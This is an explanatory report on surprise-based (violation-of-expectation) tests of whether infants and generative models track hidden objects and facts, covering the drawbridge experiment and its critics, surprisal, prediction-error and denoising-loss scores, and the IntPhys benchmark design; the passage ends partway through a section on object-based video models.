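# Do generative models keep track of hidden objects and facts? What tests based on surprise show

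## What is a surprise test, and what can it show about something hidden?

A surprise test is a way to find out what a subject expects without asking it. An experimenter shows the subject two events that are alike except that one breaks some regularity of the world. If the subject responds more strongly to that event, the experimenter has some reason to think that the subject expected the other one. Psychologists who study infants developed the procedure in the 1980s and call it the violation-of-expectation method. Machine-learning researchers have since borrowed it for models that predict video or text. The results are hardest to interpret when the regularity concerns something out of sight, such as a toy behind a screen or a letter in a closed drawer.

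### The drawbridge experiment

*Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) set the pattern for later tests. It tested object permanence, the expectation that an object continues to exist while out of sight. Jean Piaget had dated the first signs of object permanence to about nine months, because younger infants do not search for a toy under a cloth. Baillargeon and colleagues wanted a test that required no searching.

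Each infant sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage. A wooden screen lay flat on the stage floor, hinged along one edge. In the first phase, habituation, the screen repeatedly swung up and over through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until it lay flat on the far side, and then swung back, with nothing in its way. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds. The phase ended when looking time over three consecutive trials had dropped by at least half from its level on the first three, which took about seven trials on average.

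An experimenter then stood a yellow box with red stars behind the screen. The infant could see the box while the screen lay flat, but the screen hid it as it rose. Two test events alternated. In the possible event, the screen turned 120 degrees, touched the hidden box, stopped and came back. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees, through the place where the box stood, and then returned to reveal the box unharmed. The trick relied on two identical stages and a one-way mirror. At 120 degrees the experimenters switched the lights, and the infant, who saw at most a flicker, was then looking at a second stage with no box on it. The habituation event included the same switch, so any flicker was already familiar.

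The 21 infants, on average five months and twelve days old, looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of test trials, whichever event came first. If there were no true difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about four times in ten thousand (F(1,83) = 13.66, p = 0.0004). The two observers who timed the looks could not see the stage and did not know the order of the events.

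The infants had just grown tired of the full swing, so the shorter swing of the possible event was the new movement. An infant who attended only to the screen's movement and preferred novelty should therefore have looked longer at the possible event. To find the full swing odd, an infant had to take account of the hidden box, its location, and the rule that one solid thing does not pass through another. Baillargeon and colleagues used this rule, which they call the solidity principle, to test whether infants still treated the box as being there, since an infant could apply the rule to the box only if it did. Equal looking at both events would have left object permanence undecided, because an infant might keep track of the box and yet expect nothing in particular of solid objects.

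A big swing might simply be more interesting to watch than a small one, so 22 other infants went through the same procedure with the box beside the screen's path, where it blocked neither swing. Overall, they showed no preference (F(1,88) = 0.67, p = 0.42). But infants who saw the 180-degree swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials, while those who saw the 120-degree swing first looked equally at the two.

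### From infants to models

Psychologists and computer-vision researchers use the term occlusion when one object blocks another from view, as the screen blocks the box. The possible and impossible events form a matched pair, which is two stimuli that differ only in the event under test. The match here is rough because one movement is longer than the other. Looking time is a passive response, a reaction to something shown. An active response is something the subject produces, such as a search, an answer, a generated video or an action.

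Infancy researchers use "surprise" to mean that an infant has detected a violation of its expectations, whatever the infant may feel. Infants rarely look surprised at a violation and more often turn sober or go still, according to *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024). For models, surprise is a measure of how badly an observed event fits the model's prediction.

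In this report, "generative model" broadly means any model trained to predict or produce missing data, such as the next word of a text, a masked patch of an image, or the coming frames of a video. This includes V-JEPA, a video model that predicts learned features of what it was not shown rather than pixels, although its developers distinguish it from pixel generators.

Text can hide things too. A hidden fact in a text is something true in the situation described that the text does not currently state. Suppose a story says that Mara locks a letter in a desk and goes out for a walk. Ten sentences later, the text no longer says where the letter is, but it is still in the desk. An absent character's beliefs can also be hidden facts. A surprise test could use two endings, one in which Mara unlocks the desk and takes out the letter and one in which she takes out a teapot, and compare how well a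 language model predicts each.

### Three claims of rising strength

A difference between the responses to two events can support claims that vary greatly in strength, and much of the disagreement about infants comes from confusing these claims.

The weakest claim is a difference claim, which states that the subject responds differently to the two events. Supporting it requires a reliable difference across enough subjects or enough pairs of events, with the order of events balanced. If people do the measuring, they must not know which event is being shown. A difference claim implies nothing about hidden objects, because a device that registered only the amount of movement on the stage would also reliably distinguish a 180-degree swing from a 120-degree one.

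A retention claim is stronger, because it says that the subject carries information about the hidden thing while that thing is hidden. Evidence for it has to come from cases where everything visible at the test is the same and only the history differs. Margoni and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment of this form by Luo and others with six-month-olds. Some infants first learned that a box was inert, others that it moved by itself. All of them then saw a screen, with a second screen next to it, rise in front of the box and come down again to show no box. Infants who had learned that the box was inert looked longer at its disappearance. The others did not, presumably because a box that moved by itself could have slipped behind the second screen. When the experimenters took that screen away, both groups responded to the disappearance. With both screens present, the two groups watched the same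 final event, so the difference between them must come from something they brought to it.

Even so, a subject could remember the earlier scene and compare it with the later one when the screen comes down, without ever representing a box behind the screen in between. To rule this out, an experimenter has to measure something while the box is hidden. The drawbridge experiment comes closer than most, because the violation happens while the box is still out of sight. But the event ran in a loop, which in the impossible case lasted twelve seconds and hid the box for about ten of them. Total looking time doesn't show which part of the loop held an infant's attention.

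The strongest is a use claim, which says that the subject uses the retained information to form expectations or guide behaviour. If so, changing a property of the hidden thing should shift the expectation accordingly. In a 1987 experiment by Baillargeon and Graber, which Margoni and colleagues recount, infants of five and a half months watched a toy rabbit pass back and forth behind a screen with a window in its upper half. A short rabbit would pass below the window, but a tall one should have been visible through it. The infants looked longer when the tall rabbit did not appear in the window. Other infants first saw a hint, two tall rabbits standing on either side of the screen. These infants looked equally long at the tall and short rabbits, as though they had worked out that one rabbit stayed on each side of the window. The hint left the visible event unchanged but suggested a hidden arrangement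 that could explain it.

Passive measures can support the part of the use claim about expectations. The part about behaviour needs an active response, and infant studies complicate it because the same infants who look longer at an impossible event will not lift a cloth to get a toy.

### What else could make an infant look longer

Critics mostly accept that infants look longer at the full swing, but they dispute the reason. Their best-developed alternative explanation starts from how infants look at things in general.

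Infants who have seen something only briefly tend to keep looking at it, but once they have taken it in, they turn to what is new. Margoni and colleagues cite 1982 measurements by Rose and others that show how quickly this preference changes. Infants of three and a half months preferred a familiar object after looking at it for 10 seconds and a novel one after 30 seconds. At six and a half months, the times were 5 and 15 seconds. The 1985 drawbridge argument assumed that bored infants prefer novelty, which put the familiar full swing at a disadvantage. If some of the infants had not finished taking in the full swing, they would have looked longer at the impossible event because its motion was familiar, regardless of the box.

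Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, designed an experiment to separate the effects of impossibility and familiarity. Each of their 36 infants watched one of three habituation events: a full swing with no block on the stage, a 120-degree swing up to a block, or a full swing that seemed to pass through a block. Every infant then saw all three events, and also a 120-degree swing with no block. The impossible event was therefore familiar to some infants and new to others. If impossibility itself holds attention, infants should look longer at the swing through the block whatever they have watched before. If familiarity and novelty determine looking, it should depend on how a test event relates to the habituation event. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that the infants' looking followed novelty and familiarity.

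The amount of visible movement is another possible explanation, and the 1985 control experiment only partly rules it out. If infants mildly prefer the larger swing and also look longest at whatever they see first in the test phase, the two tendencies add up for infants who start with the 180-degree swing and cancel for those who start with the 120-degree swing. The control group showed this pattern on the first pair of trials. The control also changed more than whether the event was possible, because a box beside the screen draws attention away from the screen. Baillargeon and colleagues were concerned enough about this to let the infants look at the box for as long as they wanted before the test began.

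In 2006, Schöner and Thelen built a simulation of infant looking in which only activation and inhibition drive habituation and recovery. Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, reports that the simulation reproduces the drawbridge results without any concept of an object, along with order effects that had puzzled researchers. It also implies that small changes in timing or in the number of trials can reverse an outcome. The simulation shows that a simple process is enough to produce the data, which seriously weakens the argument that "only a represented box could explain this". It doesn't establish that infants work that way.

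Infants might also rely on a lingering sensory trace, like the shape that stays for a moment after one shuts one's eyes. In the drawbridge test, the screen took about three seconds to reach the box after hiding it, so a trace would have had to last that long. Five-month-olds have also succeeded after a delay of three or four minutes in a task with one visible and one hidden object, which they had never seen at the same time. A sensory trace is unlikely to last that long. Even if it did, it would itself be information about the hidden object, so it would challenge the claim that infants know something about objects but not the claim that they merely retain information about them. This matters for machines because a video model that still has the earlier frames in its input has a trace that does not fade.

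Two other objections concern the method as a whole. In 1998 Marshall Haith insisted that researchers control for every perceptual factor before crediting infants with anything cognitive. He suspected that infants who watch strange laboratory events feel little more than a vague unease. In 1997 Bogartz and others offered a purely perceptual account of the rabbit experiment, in which infants look at the rabbit's face and take in only a thin horizontal strip of the screen at that height. The strip includes part of the window when the rabbit is tall, but not when it is short. Because the window was not there during familiarization, infants would look longer at the tall rabbit simply because they notice a change in the screen.

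### The replies

Margoni and two colleagues collect the answers to these objections. One of the colleagues, Renée Baillargeon, led the original experiment, and the three say that their review is not neutral.

They first cite control data against the familiarity explanation. Infants no longer preferred the full swing when the box stood out of the way, or when Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, removed the box. A more telling result from the same experiments is that, among infants of three and a half months, those who had habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event, while those who had failed to habituate looked equally at both events. A familiarity preference should produce the opposite, since infants who have not yet taken in the full swing should be the ones who keep looking at it. Fast and slow habituators may differ in other ways,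 so this is good evidence but not proof.

A more radical remedy is to drop the habituation phase, so that no earlier trials can make one event familiar and the other novel. Wang, Baillargeon and Brueckner used such a design in 2004, and Margoni and colleagues describe an older example from Needham and Baillargeon in 1993. Infants of four and a half months saw a gloved hand release a box either on a platform or in mid-air beside it, and the box stayed put in both cases. They looked longer at the box in mid-air. When the hand kept hold of the box in the same two positions, the difference disappeared. Nothing in that experiment was hidden, so it supports the method but not any particular finding about object permanence. Dropping habituation removes preferences that the experiment itself creates, but not those that infants bring with them, such as a liking for larger movements or odder arrangements,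 so the condition with the hand still on the box is as important as the missing habituation phase.

Infants' mistakes are also evidence against a general response to oddity. According to Margoni and colleagues, infants of two and a half months seem to follow a crude rule that anything behind a screen is hidden. When an object passed behind a screen with a low window and appeared in the window, as any object would, infants of that age looked longer. From about three months, infants expect the object to appear in such a window. A fixed preference for busier displays should not give way to that expectation within two or three weeks, so the younger infants probably didn't look longer just because an object in the window gave them more to look at.

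Margoni and colleagues answer the thin-strip account differently, by arguing that it is implausible. They do not find it credible that infants never looked up at the rest of the screen, even when the rabbit was gone and there was nothing else to see, or that infants who had noticed the window on one trial were unaware of it on the next. They argue more generally that one can invent dozens of low-level explanations for any result, but only a few are plausible descriptions of how infants take in a scene, and experimenters can test those few.

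This seems fair for infants, because a good deal is known independently about their eyes and memory. It doesn't help with a neural network. A video model's prediction error could plausibly depend on a thin strip of pixels or the average brightness of a frame, and researchers often find that trained networks rely on cues of that sort. Someone who runs a surprise test on a model therefore has to match the stimuli more closely, to rule out many explanations that an infant researcher may dismiss as implausible.

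### Pooled data, and the case for giving up

Single experiments with twenty infants could never have settled a dispute like this, because an effect of modest size is easy to miss or to exaggerate in so small a sample. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infants between three and twelve months old. For each study they computed two differences from three consecutive trials:

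- response to the unexpected = looking at the first unexpected event − looking at the first expected event
- response to visual novelty = looking at the first expected event − looking at the last habituation or familiarization trial

Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected than at expected events, a ratio of roughly 1.25. In standardized units, which divide the difference by the spread of the looking times, the effect was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.37. The effect for visual novelty was 0.24, not reliably different from the effect for unexpected events. In 62 of the 76 studies, infants looked longer at the unexpected event. One statistical test showed signs that studies with small or negative effects had gone unpublished, and another showed none. Correcting for such missing studies lowered the estimate to 0.17 or 0.23, depending on the method.

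So the difference claim holds for this literature as a whole. Kunin and colleagues also tested whether the response to the unexpected is just a response to novelty. If the two are one process, the same factors should make both larger or smaller, but they did not. The response to visual novelty was larger in studies that habituated infants fully than in studies with a fixed number of introductory trials, but the response to the unexpected did not differ between the two kinds of study. The response to the unexpected was smaller in older infants, while the response to visual novelty showed no reliable change with age.

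Part of the first contrast may come from arithmetic, because habituation stops when looking has fallen and the novelty measure subtracts the looking time on that low last trial. The other half of the contrast doesn't have this problem and bears directly on the drawbridge experiment. If unfinished habituation created the preference for unexpected events, studies with full habituation should show less of it, but the pooled data give no reliable sign of that. It also didn't matter whether the expected event was visually more novel than the unexpected one, as in the drawbridge design, or equally novel. The pooled data show that the method generally measures more than visual novelty, but they include no drawbridge experiment, and many of the studies concern agents' goals and involve no hidden object. They therefore can't confirm the original reading of the 1985 experiment, and the results of Bogartz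 and colleagues still count against that reading. The rabbit experiment with its hint and the experiments with inert and self-propelled boxes support object permanence in young infants better than the drawbridge experiment does.

Paulus wants psychologists to abandon violation-of-expectation tests, and his argument does not depend on whether the effect is real. He ranks four ways of using infants' looking by the number of assumptions each requires. In the one that requires the fewest, researchers show an infant two pictures side by side and record which one the infant prefers, so the inference stays close to the measurement. Violation-of-expectation tests require the most. Researchers must first infer surprise from longer looking, but people also stare out of fear, desire or disgust. They must then infer a specific piece of knowledge from the surprise. He thinks this second inference is just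 as weak, because a difference between two events is not enough to identify the rich concept the researcher had in mind.

Paulus's main illustration involves a hidden fact. In a 2005 experiment by Onishi and Baillargeon, 15-month-old infants watched a woman hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box. The toy then moved by itself into a yellow box, either while she watched or while she was away. If she had seen the move, infants looked longer when she reached into the green box; if she had not, they looked longer when she reached into the yellow one, as if they had kept track of what she believed. Paulus lists the assumptions behind this interpretation: that infants understand what a person wearing a visor can see, that a toy moving by itself does not distract them, and that a woman who reaches into a box without taking anything out seems to them to be searching for the toy. He adds that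 Low and Edwards showed adults three scenarios from studies of this type, and the adults found only one plausible.

He also objects that when older children fail at tasks infants had seemingly mastered, defenders can call the harder tasks too demanding, and then no result can count against the looking data. The objection has some merit. Margoni and colleagues list many reasons why infants may fail a surprise test despite having the knowledge it tests for, including fast pacing, too many introductory trials and anxiety. They also discuss a few experiments in which infants looked longer at the expected event, and attribute each result to some extra process. They call these explanations tentative, though follow-up experiments support some of them. The pooled studies also help answer the objection, since effects that ran in either direction at random would be unlikely to come out positive in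 62 of 76 cases.

Defenders of the method reply to the charge that looking is ambiguous by pointing to other evidence of surprise. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) review evidence in favour of the method in a commentary on the same question, and by their count it has been used in thousands of studies. Margoni and colleagues cite experiments in which infants' pupils widen at violations, their brain responses change, and they handle an object that has just done something impossible in ways that seem to test what it did. Fear or disgust would not explain that last behaviour well. These findings support the inference from looking to surprise more strongly than Paulus allows. His doubt about the inference from surprise to knowledge is harder to answer, because researchers can address it only one expectation at a time, with controls like the two rabbits beside the screen.

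Margoni and colleagues caution that a looking-time test gives only a yes-or-no answer, a limit that people who test models could easily overlook. If the difference in looking time between two events is twice as large in one task as in another, that does not mean infants found the violation twice as surprising or held the expectation twice as firmly.

Testing a model avoids some of the problems of testing infants. The experimenter computes the model's surprise as a number from its predictions, instead of inferring it from a stare that might mean fear or boredom. Because fatigue isn't a factor, the experimenter can run the same model on thousands of pairs, so small samples are no longer a problem. But concluding from surprise that the model tracks a hidden object or fact requires as large an inference as it does with infants.

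## How is surprise computed in a model?

The method for computing a model's surprise depends on what the model outputs. A language model gives a probability for every possible next word. Most video predictors give a single guess about the next frames, and many video generators only estimate the noise in a corrupted video. Researchers report surprise scores for all of these models, but the scores measure different quantities.

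### Surprisal

If a model assigns probabilities to the possible next observations, its surprise at what follows is the surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what occurred:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log p(\text{what occurred} \mid \text{what came before})$$

An event that is certain to happen has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal rises without limit as the probability approaches zero. Surprisal is measured in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm. An event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and an event with a probability of 1% has 4.61 nats. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it, so the surprisals of the steps add up to the surprisal of the whole sequence.

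This makes language models easy to score. To test the story in which Mara locks a letter in her desk, an experimenter feeds the story to the model, reads off the probability of each word in an ending, and adds up the surprisals. The ending with the teapot should have a higher total than the ending with the letter. But this comparison isn't fair yet, because "teapot" may be the rarer word, with a higher surprisal whatever is in the desk, and a longer ending accumulates more surprisal than a shorter one. Experimenters usually correct for word rarity by adding a second story in which Mara locks up a teapot, so that each ending is expected in one story and unexpected in the other.

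Few video models output probabilities. *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) introduces one that does, ADEPT, which is built around explicit objects. ADEPT converts each frame into a list of rough shapes with positions and velocities, and keeps many weighted guesses about the scene, including what is behind a screen. A physics engine moves every guess forward one step. The probability of the next observation is the weighted average of its probability under each guess. If most guesses place a cube behind the screen and the screen comes down to reveal an empty floor, that average is low and the surprisal is high.

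A strict physics engine would assign almost zero probability to the cube's disappearance, and hardly any guess would fit the new frame. Smith and colleagues therefore let objects appear, vanish or change speed for no reason, with very low probability. The size of ADEPT's surprisal when something vanishes depends partly on the probability they chose.

### Prediction error

For a model that outputs one guess, surprise is the prediction error, the distance between the guess and what followed. The guess may consist of pixels or of features, which are numbers that a network has learned to use to describe each patch of video. V-JEPA, introduced in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), predicts features. It has an encoder, which turns the visible video into features, and a predictor, which infers the features of the missing parts. Training hides large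 blocks of the video and adjusts both networks to reduce the absolute difference between the predicted features and the features of the hidden blocks. A second encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first one's, computes the hidden blocks' features.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, turned this training task into a surprise test by hiding the future instead of a block. They cut a video $V$ into overlapping windows. The first $C$ frames of a window are the context, which the model receives, and the next $M$ frames are the target, which it has to predict. For the window that starts at frame $t$, the surprise is

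$$S_t = \left\| \, p_\phi\big(f_\theta(V_{t:t+C})\big) - g_\psi\big(V_{t:t+C+M}\big) \right\|_1$$

The encoder $f_\theta$ turns the context frames into features, and the predictor $p_\phi$ predicts the features of the target frames from them. The second encoder $g_\psi$ processes the whole window, and the experimenter keeps only its features for the target frames. The bars with the subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of target features. For a model that predicts pixels, the formula is the same, except that normalised pixels replace the features from $g_\psi$. *LeWorldModel* (2026) uses this kind of measure to compare predicted with actual futures when an object suddenly changes colour or jumps to a random place.

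On IntPhys, a benchmark of computer-generated videos about seven seconds long, Garrido and colleagues keep every other frame, or 7.5 frames per second. Each window has 16 frames and covers about two seconds. A new window starts every two frames, which gives roughly 17 windows per video.

The length of the window limits what the score can detect. If an object stays behind a screen for longer than a window lasts, no window contains both the last view of the object and the moment the screen comes down. The error at that moment then can't depend on whether an object was there before. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to the benchmark, explicitly requires the events that a prediction depends on to lie within the context. An experimenter can make a 16-frame window cover more time by dropping frames, but then motion becomes jerky and harder to predict.

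Because $g_\psi$ encodes the target frames together with the context, its features for an empty floor may depend on what stood there earlier. Some of the error in an impossible video could therefore come from how the encoder represents an odd sequence rather than from a wrong prediction.

### Denoising loss

Many text-to-video generators are diffusion models, which produce a video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. During training, the program adds noise to real videos and the network learns to estimate that noise. These models don't output the probability of a video, and those that take only text as input have no mode for continuing a given clip.

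Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, score these models by how well they remove noise from a finished video. They mix a video $x$ with noise $\varepsilon$ to get a corrupted version $x_k$, where $k$ says how strong the noise is. The network $\varepsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise from the corrupted version, and the denoising loss is the average squared error of that estimate:

$$L(x) = \text{average over } k \text{ and } \varepsilon \text{ of } \left\| \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_k, k) \right\|^2$$

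One method averages the model's loss over ten evenly spaced noise levels and corrupts both videos in a pair with the same noise, so that neither gets easier noise by luck. The video with the lower loss counts as more likely under the model.

The justification for using the denoising loss to measure surprise is incomplete. In theory, the loss is an upper bound on surprisal, apart from a constant. Yuan and colleagues treat a lower loss as equivalent to a higher likelihood, which doesn't follow from a bound. For example, two videos with losses of 10 and 11 could have surprisals of 9.8 and 9.1 on the same scale, so the video with the higher loss would be less surprising. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the loss is a good stand-in for surprisal.

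Yuan and colleagues tested this measure against human judgement. They had each model generate 120 videos from prompts describing twelve simple physical scenes, such as colliding balls, draped cloth and moving shadows, and people rated the physics of each video from 1 to 5. The researchers then ranked the models by these ratings and by denoising loss on matched pairs, and compared the two rankings. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.44. Without ties, that means the rankings agreed on which model was better for about 72% of all pairs of models. Three automatic judges, models that rate generated videos directly, reached 0.39, 0.33 and −0.09. Agreement varied by scene, from 0.56 for a cube falling on a pyramid of balls to −0.09 for a falling droplet.

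The score was also nearly unrelated to standard measures of visual quality, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.15. A given model had a lower loss on the same kind of video at most noise levels, and rewording the prompts in eight ways made no significant difference in the four scenes where Yuan and colleagues tried it. These checks support using the loss to rank models. They give much weaker support for drawing conclusions from one model's losses on a single pair of videos, and none of the twelve scenes is about an object behind a screen. The network also receives a noisy copy of the entire video, including its ending, so the loss reflects how well the parts of the video fit together rather than how well earlier frames predict later ones.

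### From windows to whole videos

A sliding window yields one number for each position, and a test needs one number for each video. Garrido and colleagues compute both the average and the maximum:

$$\text{AvgSurprise} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t S_t \qquad\qquad \text{MaxSurprise} = \max_t S_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of frames. Dividing by the number of windows would be more natural, but the choice doesn't affect which of two equally long videos scores higher. Smith and colleagues use the maximum. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) do the equivalent in *IntPhys 2019*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, by giving each video the plausibility of its least plausible frame.

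Averaging the error works well for a matched pair of videos, because the two share most of their content and the error from the shared windows cancels in the comparison. Taking the maximum error can fail, because an ordinary event, such as an object entering at the edge of the picture, may cause the largest error in both videos and mask the violation.

The usual measure for matched pairs is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the impossible video gets the higher surprise. Random guessing gives 50%. Smith and colleagues extend the measure to groups with several videos of each kind by counting the impossible-possible pairings in which the impossible video gets the higher surprise.

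Judging a video without its partner is much harder, because some scenes are less predictable than others. An impossible event in a plain scene can produce less error than a normal event in a busy one. Riochet and colleagues test this ability by pooling all the videos and measuring how often a model scores a random impossible video as more plausible than a random possible one.

In Garrido and colleagues' results for object permanence, a violation raised surprise only slightly. The average surprise was about 0.57 for the impossible videos and 0.56 for the possible ones, with a standard deviation between videos of 0.012 to 0.016. Within pairs, the impossible video scored 0.0078 higher on average, which is about half of the ordinary spread between scenes. Comparing the two videos in a matched pair removes that spread, which remains when a video is judged alone. The maximum does better than the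 average on single videos because it ignores the uneventful windows that make up most of an average. For hidden violations of object permanence, the largest V-JEPA model had an error rate below 1% on pairs and 39% on single videos when surprise was averaged. With the maximum, the rates were 8% and 28%.

Garrido and colleagues also use a minimum. They hold the start and length of a window fixed, move the boundary between context and target, and keep the lowest surprise. They do this to filter out spikes from ordinary events. If a ball rolls into view at the fifth frame of a window, a model with a two-frame context can't predict it, but with a six-frame context the ball is already visible and the error drops. However, this would also filter out a violation at the fifth frame, such as a disappearance. With contexts of up to ten frames in a 16-frame window, only events in the last six frames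 are always in the target. Violations still register because the window slides, so each one falls within those last six frames at some point.

On their other benchmarks, Garrido and colleagues instead report the score at the context length that worked best for each physical property. This shows what a model can do under favourable settings, but it can also raise any model's score by luck. They apply the same selection to untrained networks, so the gap between trained and untrained networks is more informative than the score itself. An experimenter can also measure surprise only at the time and place of the violation, as *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) does.

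### Why prediction error is not a degree of belief

A model can make a large prediction error without having been confident and wrong, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a screen is about to come down, and the evidence so far gives a probability $p$ that an object is behind it. Code "present" as 1 and "absent" as 0, and let the model output a single number $x$. Assume that training has worked perfectly, so $x$ minimises the expected error.

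If training penalises the squared error, the expected penalty is $p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x = p$, the mean of the outcomes. At $p = 0.6$ the model outputs 0.6, which is roughly an image of the object at 60% opacity. Its error is 0.4 of the distance between the outcomes if the object is there and 0.6 if it is not.

If training penalises the absolute error, the expected penalty is $p(1-x) + (1-p)x$, which equals $p + (1-2p)x$. This is a straight line in $x$, so the minimum lies at one end. Whenever $p$ is above one half, the best output is 1. The model's output then shows which outcome is likelier, but not how likely it is.

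| Probability of "present" | Squared-error predictor: error if present / absent | Absolute-error predictor: error if present / absent | Surprisal in nats if present / absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0 / 1 | 0.67 / 0.71 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0 / 1 | 0.51 / 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0 / 1 | 0.01 / 4.61 |

The absolute-error predictor makes the same errors whether an outcome is close to a coin toss or almost certain. Only surprisal becomes very large when an almost certain outcome fails to happen.

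V-JEPA trains on the absolute error, so the middle column applies to it, at least as an idealisation. Its real predictions involve thousands of features, each with many possible values, and an ideal predictor would output the median of each. Medians can shift gradually as the evidence changes, so the collapse need not be as complete as in the example. But the training objective doesn't require the size of the error to follow the probability.

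In the squared-error column, the error when the object is absent equals $p$, but reading $p$ from a measured error requires knowing how far apart the two outcomes are. If they are 10 units apart, a probability of 0.6 gives an error of 6 when the object is absent. If they are about 6 units apart, because the object is smaller or the encoder gives it less weight, a probability of 0.99 gives the same error. An experimenter who can generate both endings can at least check which one the prediction is closer to.

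Pairwise accuracy has a related limit, because it doesn't measure how strongly a model prefers the correct outcome. In every row of the table, "absent" gets the higher score, so a model that always gives the correct outcome a probability of 0.51 reaches 100% pairwise accuracy. An accuracy of 98% means that the model orders nearly all pairs correctly, possibly with only a very slight preference in each. Margoni and colleagues warn against inferring the strength of an infant's expectation from its looking time, and the same caution applies to prediction errors.

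### Four videos from two beginnings and two endings

A higher score for impossible videos is informative only if those videos aren't harder to predict for some irrelevant reason. Riochet and colleagues designed IntPhys to rule out many such reasons. In the simplest version, one or two objects stand on a floor. A screen rises until it hides them, then comes down to show one or two objects. Combining both beginnings with both endings gives four videos. The number of objects stays the same in the two possible videos and changes in the two impossible ones. The possible pair and the impossible pair contain exactly the same frames and differ only in which beginning goes with which ending.

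A model's surprise might depend on the beginning and the ending of a video separately. For example, its errors may be larger when there are two objects on the floor, or when the last frames are bright. $F_1$ and $F_2$ are its errors on the beginnings with one and two objects, and $G_1$ and $G_2$ are its errors on the endings. We can leave out the screen's movement because it is the same in all four videos.

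| | Ending with one object | Ending with two objects |
|---|---|---|
| **Beginning with one object** | $F_1 + G_1$ (possible) | $F_1 + G_2$ (impossible) |
| **Beginning with two objects** | $F_2 + G_1$ (impossible) | $F_2 + G_2$ (possible) |

The scores of the two possible videos add up to $F_1 + G_1 + F_2 + G_2$, and so do the scores of the two impossible ones. The model also gets only 50% on pairs that share a beginning. It orders the pair that begins with one object correctly if $G_2 > G_1$, and the pair that begins with two correctly if $G_1 > G_2$. Exactly one of these holds, so it gets one pair right and one wrong. The same is true of pairs that share an ending, with $F_1$ and $F_2$ in place of $G_1$ and $G_2$.

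If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are equal, both pairs are ties, and the score depends on how the scoring rule counts ties. Riochet and colleagues count an error only when the impossible videos in a set score as strictly more plausible than the possible ones, so a model that gave every video the same score would make no errors. Smith and colleagues' formula would give that model an accuracy of zero. Counting a tie as half correct gives the expected 50%.

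The argument also relies on adding errors up, as the average does, and it can fail when a video is scored by its maximum error. For example, a model without memory might make an error of $a$ on scenes with one object and a larger error of $b$ on scenes with two. Its maximum is then $a$ for the video that shows one object throughout and $b$ for the other three. The impossible videos total $2b$ and the possible ones only $a + b$, so the model gets the whole set right by the rule of Riochet and colleagues. Counting ties as half, it orders 75% of the pairs correctly. This advantage disappears if the largest error comes from the moving screen, because then all four videos tie. Riochet and colleagues scored their own two networks by the least plausible frame, but both stayed close to 50% when the change happened behind the screen, so there is no sign that they benefited. Later models scored by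 their maximum still need to be checked for this advantage.

*IntPhys 2* keeps the four-video design and extends it to other kinds of events. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick obstacle on it. Changing course is possible only if the obstacle is there, and rolling straight is possible only if it isn't. The photorealistic settings make it harder to match the videos exactly, because clouds and wind alter the pixels slightly between recordings. Bordes and colleagues therefore provide five scenes rendered three times each. If a model's surprise varies as much between renderings of the same event as between a possible and an impossible event, the second difference means little.

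A model can score reliably above 50% on average surprise only if it combines information from before and after the screen, so such a score is good evidence for what the first section called a retention claim. But several simple strategies also combine information this way. One is to copy the last clear view. A predictor that outputs the frame from just before the screen rose makes no error when that scene returns and a large error when it doesn't, so it gets every stationary set right. It needs only that frame, which may still be in the context window.

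Moving objects make literal copying less useful, because they reappear in a different place. A model could still compare a cruder quantity, such as the number of objects in view or the total area of some colour. Riochet and colleagues made this harder by including a condition in which two violations cancel out. An object that is absent at first appears after one passage behind a screen and is gone again after another, or the reverse. The first and last segments match, so a model that compares only those two fails, but one that compares each view with the one before it would still pass. Riochet and colleagues suspect that some of their human participants missed the disappearance in between because they checked whether the number of objects was the same at the start and the end.

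## Are video models more surprised when a hidden object vanishes or changes?

In simple computer-generated scenes, the best video models nearly always make a larger prediction error when an object goes behind a screen and doesn't return, or returns with a different shape. In photorealistic scenes that hide objects for longer, the same models do barely better than chance. The first models to do well on such tests were given much knowledge about objects in advance.

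### Models that start with objects

ADEPT, the 2019 model that keeps weighted guesses about what is behind a screen, got both its definition of an object and its physics from its designers. Its vision network learned to turn a frame into a list of shapes, but a hand-written physics engine supplies the rule that a hidden cube stays where it is. ADEPT's surprise at a missing cube shows that tracking objects this way is enough to pass the test, but not that a network can learn from video that the cube should still be there.

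PLATO, which Piloto and others published in 2022, had no physics engine and had to learn from video how objects move and persist. But Bordes and colleagues point out that it relied on segmentation masks. These mark the pixels that belong to each object, so PLATO didn't have to learn what counts as an object. Piloto and others found that its success depended critically on representing each object separately.

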